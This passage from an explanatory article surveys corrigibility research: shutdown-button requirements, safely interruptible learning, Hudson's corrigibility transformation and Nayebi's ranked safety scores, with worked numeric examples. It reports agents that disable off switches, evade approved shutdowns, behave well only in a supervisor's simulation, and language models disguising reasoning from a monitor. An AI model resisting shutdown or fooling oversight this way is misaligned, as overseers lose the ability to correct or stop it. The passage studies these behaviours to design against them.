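- The agent shuts down when somebody presses it.
- The agent doesn't try to prevent the press.
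- The agent doesn't try to cause the press.
- Any agents it builds also obey the button.
- Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal goal.

They found no design that met all five. Holtman's safety layer, which makes the agent calculate its own compensation at the moment of the press, meets them as long as nothing in the environment is strong enough to break it. But Holtman's later work describes an agent that meets all five and is still less corrigible than people would like.

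None of these papers considers a charge for questions, so what follows is inference. A designer can add one but must account for it when setting the reward for shutting down. If the agent expects to earn 10 from its remaining work and to lose 3 by asking questions, carrying on is worth only 7. In the example above, the upper limit on the shutdown reward falls from 10.25 to 7.25, so an agent that still receives 10 for shutting down has a reason to get itself shut down.

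The compensation must also exclude refusals that follow the agent's own questions. In the running example from the off-switch game, where the action has a 10% chance of doing harm, acting is worth 7 and asking is worth 9 before the charge. If the designer adjusts the agent's reward after each refusal to match what acting would have brought, asking is also worth 7, and any charge stops the agent from asking. If the designer makes this adjustment only when the agent is stopped without having asked, asking is still worth 9, and the agent asks at any charge below 2. Making an agent indifferent to being stopped can therefore keep it from resisting correction, but it gives the agent no new reason to ask.

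### Learning as if nobody will interfere

An agent that learns by trial and error may learn to resist interruption if it is interrupted during training. If people often stop a robot near a doorway, it may learn to avoid the doorway. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) looked for learning methods that avoid this effect. It modelled an interruption as a temporary switch to some other fixed behaviour, and showed that such interruptions don't distort what Q-learning learns, but do distort what a similar method called Sarsa learns unless a designer modifies it.

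*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to any situation where the action carried out may differ from the one the agent chose. The outcome depends on how the learning method calculates the value of the next situation. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a target, but a supervisor stops it half the time on the direct route, leaving it with 0. It can instead take a detour to disable its off switch, which reduces its reward by 1.

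Q-learning values each place by the best action available there. When the supervisor stops the agent, the method lowers its estimate for stopping, not for moving on. It therefore values the direct route at 10 and the detour at 9, so the agent takes the direct route. Langlois and Everitt's "Empirical Sarsa" values a place by what actually happened next. It values the direct route at 5, so the agent takes the detour. Evolution strategies, which try whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, also lead the agent to take the detour. "Virtual Sarsa" uses the action the agent would have chosen next, and behaves like Q-learning.

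Langlois and Everitt tested the four methods in three small worlds. In one, the agent could disable its off switch. In another, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. In the third, it chose between a simulated task and a real one that paid more. Both tasks had a flaw that the agent could exploit for extra reward. Before letting the agent do the real task, a supervisor ran its policy in the simulation and aborted the task if the agent exploited the flaw there.

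| Method | Disables the switch | Drinks the whisky | With the supervisor's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Chooses the real task, tries to exploit the flaw and gets caught |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulated task, where nobody steps in, and exploits the flaw |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in the real task |

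The results in the last column were the same in all 100 training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned the least there, but Langlois and Everitt argue that they may be the best choice because they let the supervisor see the flaw. The whisky results show a drawback, which is that a method that ignores interruptions also ignores damage the agent does to its own ability to act.

The guarantee covers what the agent learns from interruptions. The experiments didn't include policy gradient methods, the usual way to train language models with reinforcement learning. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) points out that Orseau and Armstrong's version also needs a model of the world that leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signals.

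Langlois and Everitt don't discuss charges either, but their analysis suggests that a charge for questions would lower the value of asking without changing how the method treats interruptions. A charge for interventions would be harmless to Q-learning only if the program attached it to the act of stopping, which the agent never plans to choose. Suppose the charge is 3 and the program instead subtracts it whenever the agent enters the supervised place and somebody steps in. The direct route is then worth 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, which is less than the detour, so the agent disables its switch.

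These methods don't make an agent ask. As with reward labels, a plain Q-learner avoids requesting information when there is a penalty for asking, unless the reply becomes part of what it observes and can act on. If a person refuses permission only by blocking the action, Q-learning values the proposed action as though it had gone ahead. That value doesn't include the harm the person prevented, so the agent has no reason to accept a penalty for asking permission.

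### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's corrigibility transformation changes the agent's goal instead of its learning method. It was first published in 2025 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. An "update" here means that people change the agent's goal or shut it down through an approved channel.

1. The designer adds a choice to every action. The agent either accepts or rejects any update that arrives while it acts, and rejecting is free.
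2. The agent predicts how much its original goal would gain in the long run if it took the action and rejected updates.
3. It receives this prediction as its reward, whether it actually accepts updates or rejects them.
4. It receives a small bonus, δ, for accepting.
5. The program pays the reward as soon as the agent has chosen, before the action takes effect, and the agent gives no weight to later rewards.

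In symbols, the reward is

*R* = *Q*(action, reject) + δ × *A*,

where *Q* is the prediction and *A* is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it rejects them.

The free option to reject matters even though the agent ends up not using it. Under the original goal, it makes any more laborious way of preventing an update a waste of effort, and the prediction in step 2 carries this over to the new goal. The agent receives the same prediction whether it accepts or rejects, so it loses nothing by accepting, and the bonus gives it a reason to accept. Because the agent receives its reward early, in step 5, it also can't raise that reward by tampering with its own beliefs or goal. Hudson regards that kind of tampering as a major flaw of utility indifference.

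In Hudson's example, an agent heads for a target across a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. The agent can first detour to a button that prevents such requests. Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour subtracts 1, the tile triggers a request half the time, and δ is 0.5.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, reject shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.5 |
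| Press the button, reject shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.5 |

With the original goal, the agent goes directly and refuses to shut down. If the designer bans refusals, the agent's best remaining option is to press the button, which yields 9 instead of 5. A large reward for shutting down gives the agent a reason to step back onto the tile until a request comes. With the transformed goal, the agent goes directly and accepts the request.

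Hudson tested this in a grid with two kinds of shutdown tile, only one of which sent requests through the approved channel. Each tile triggered a shutdown 90% of the time unless the agent disabled it. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted an approved shutdown in 89% of tests with both tiles active and 92% with only the approved one active, about as often as requests arrived. Every other version did so in less than 10%. When the approved tile was off, the transformed agents always reached the target. Agents that couldn't refuse requests learned to evade them instead, pressing the button that blocks approved requests in 63% and 80% of tests.

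In another grid, agents earned reward for picking fruit, and picking supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that made them leave unripe fruit alone. Where fruit was plentiful, agents with the transformed goal accepted the update in 98% of tests, compared with 5% after ordinary training. A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well there, but less well where fruit was scarcer. Agents that couldn't refuse updates avoided the supervised fruit and also picked a third fewer ripe fruits.

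Both grids are tiny. Hudson also tried the idea on language models by changing only their prompts, which made them far less likely to disguise their written reasoning to keep a monitor from catching them and shutting them down. The conference's summary of *Corrigibility Transformation* calls this a coding test. A commenter on *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a forum post about the method, objects that it suits agents that estimate the value of each action, whereas developers now mostly train policies directly. Hudson's grid agents did both, using one network with separate outputs for choosing actions and predicting value, but it is still unclear whether this works for training large language models.

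The proof requires that the agent's original goal does not include preserving that goal, and that an action has the same results whatever the goal of the agent taking it. It also requires that blocking updates by other means takes some effort. If pressing the button took none, the agent would have no reason to leave it alone. An agent that accepts every update may still do damage before anyone sends one.

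Hudson doesn't analyse a charge for questions, but the transformation seems compatible with one. The designer subtracts the charge in the original goal before applying the transformation. In the off-switch example, asking is worth 8 after a charge of 1, and acting is worth 7. The transformed goal adds the same bonus to both, so the agent asks in the same cases as before and also accepts updates.

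Penalizing the agent for interventions can undo the transformation. Suppose the original goal subtracts 5 each time people request a shutdown, even if the agent rejects the request. Under that goal, the direct route is then worth 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 and pressing the button is worth 9, so the transformed agent presses the button. If the designer instead subtracts a penalty from the final reward whenever the agent accepts an update, the agent rejects updates when the penalty exceeds δ.

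The transformation also limits what the agent will ask. It will pay for an answer that helps it pursue its present goal. But if it asks whether that goal is right and people reply by sending an update, the prediction in step 2 assumes that the agent rejects the update. Asking therefore has no value to the agent, and any charge stops it from doing so. The agent would accept the same update if people sent it unprompted, but they would have to notice for themselves that the goal is wrong.

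### Ranking deference above the task

In all the remedies so far, whether the agent asks depends on its goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead proposes rewarding the agent directly for asking. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five scores, with weights far enough apart that a lower-priority score can't outweigh a higher-priority one.

| Rank | Score |
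|---|---|
| 1. Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off |
| 2. Switch access | A penalty for changing how likely the off switch is to work |
| 3. Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent tells people is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4. Caution | A penalty for changing what could still be achieved later |
| 5. Task | Ordinary usefulness, between −*B* and *B* |

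Suppose *B* is 10 and the task has a weight of 1. In the most favourable case, Nayebi's conditions allow weights of 43, 23, 22 and 21 for the other four. An agent that acts alone instead of waiting loses 2 × 43 = 86 points of deference, while the task score can change by at most 20. Even if truthfulness, caution and the task all favoured acting alone as strongly as possible, waiting would still score 1 point higher.

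For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits for approval, keeps the off switch working and tells the truth. This holds whatever the person and the agent each know, so it rules out the cases in the off-switch game where a better-informed person receives fewer questions. It also holds if the person makes mistakes. Obedience alone doesn't guarantee a good outcome, so to show that people benefit on average, Nayebi also assumes that they refuse whenever they expect an action to be worse than shutdown, and that immediate shutdown does no harm on average.

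The scores are separate because, as Nayebi also proves, no single reward of the usual kind, added up over time, can meet all five Soares requirements in every environment where the agent could tamper with its reward and the reward mistakenly favours some catastrophes.

The guarantee for longer tasks is much weaker. It limits the chance of a violation when the agent has learned the scores imperfectly, but its conditions can hold only if the agent gives a reward one step later less than a tenth of the weight of a reward now. This follows from the required gaps between the weights but isn't stated in the paper. The limit also rises very quickly with the length of the task. If a reward one step later has a weight of 0.09, ten steps multiply the effect of the agent's errors by nearly three billion. The theorem therefore guarantees little about an agent that plans ahead. In the 2026 version, Nayebi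 cautions that the results aren't a ready-made solution for current language models.

Nayebi doesn't include a charge for asking, but we can work out its effect from the weights. If the charge is part of the task score and that score stays within its limits, the agent still asks before every action, because deference outranks the task. If the designer instead subtracts the charge from the total, the proof holds only while the charge is smaller than the guaranteed margin, which is 1 point in this example. But with a person who answers reliably, the agent would still ask about everything at a charge of 80 and would ask about nothing at 150. The reward for deference is the same for trivial and dangerous actions, so over most of the range the charge can't make the agent more selective.

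Under this design, an agent asks permission even when nobody reads its requests, because it gets its point for waiting either way. It gets no such reward for asking what people want or whether the task is the right one. To reduce the number of requests without weakening deference, the designer could limit the deference score to actions such as payments and deletions, as with the mandatory questions described earlier. The designer could then penalize the agent for its other questions without the penalty ever conflicting with the rule that it must wait.
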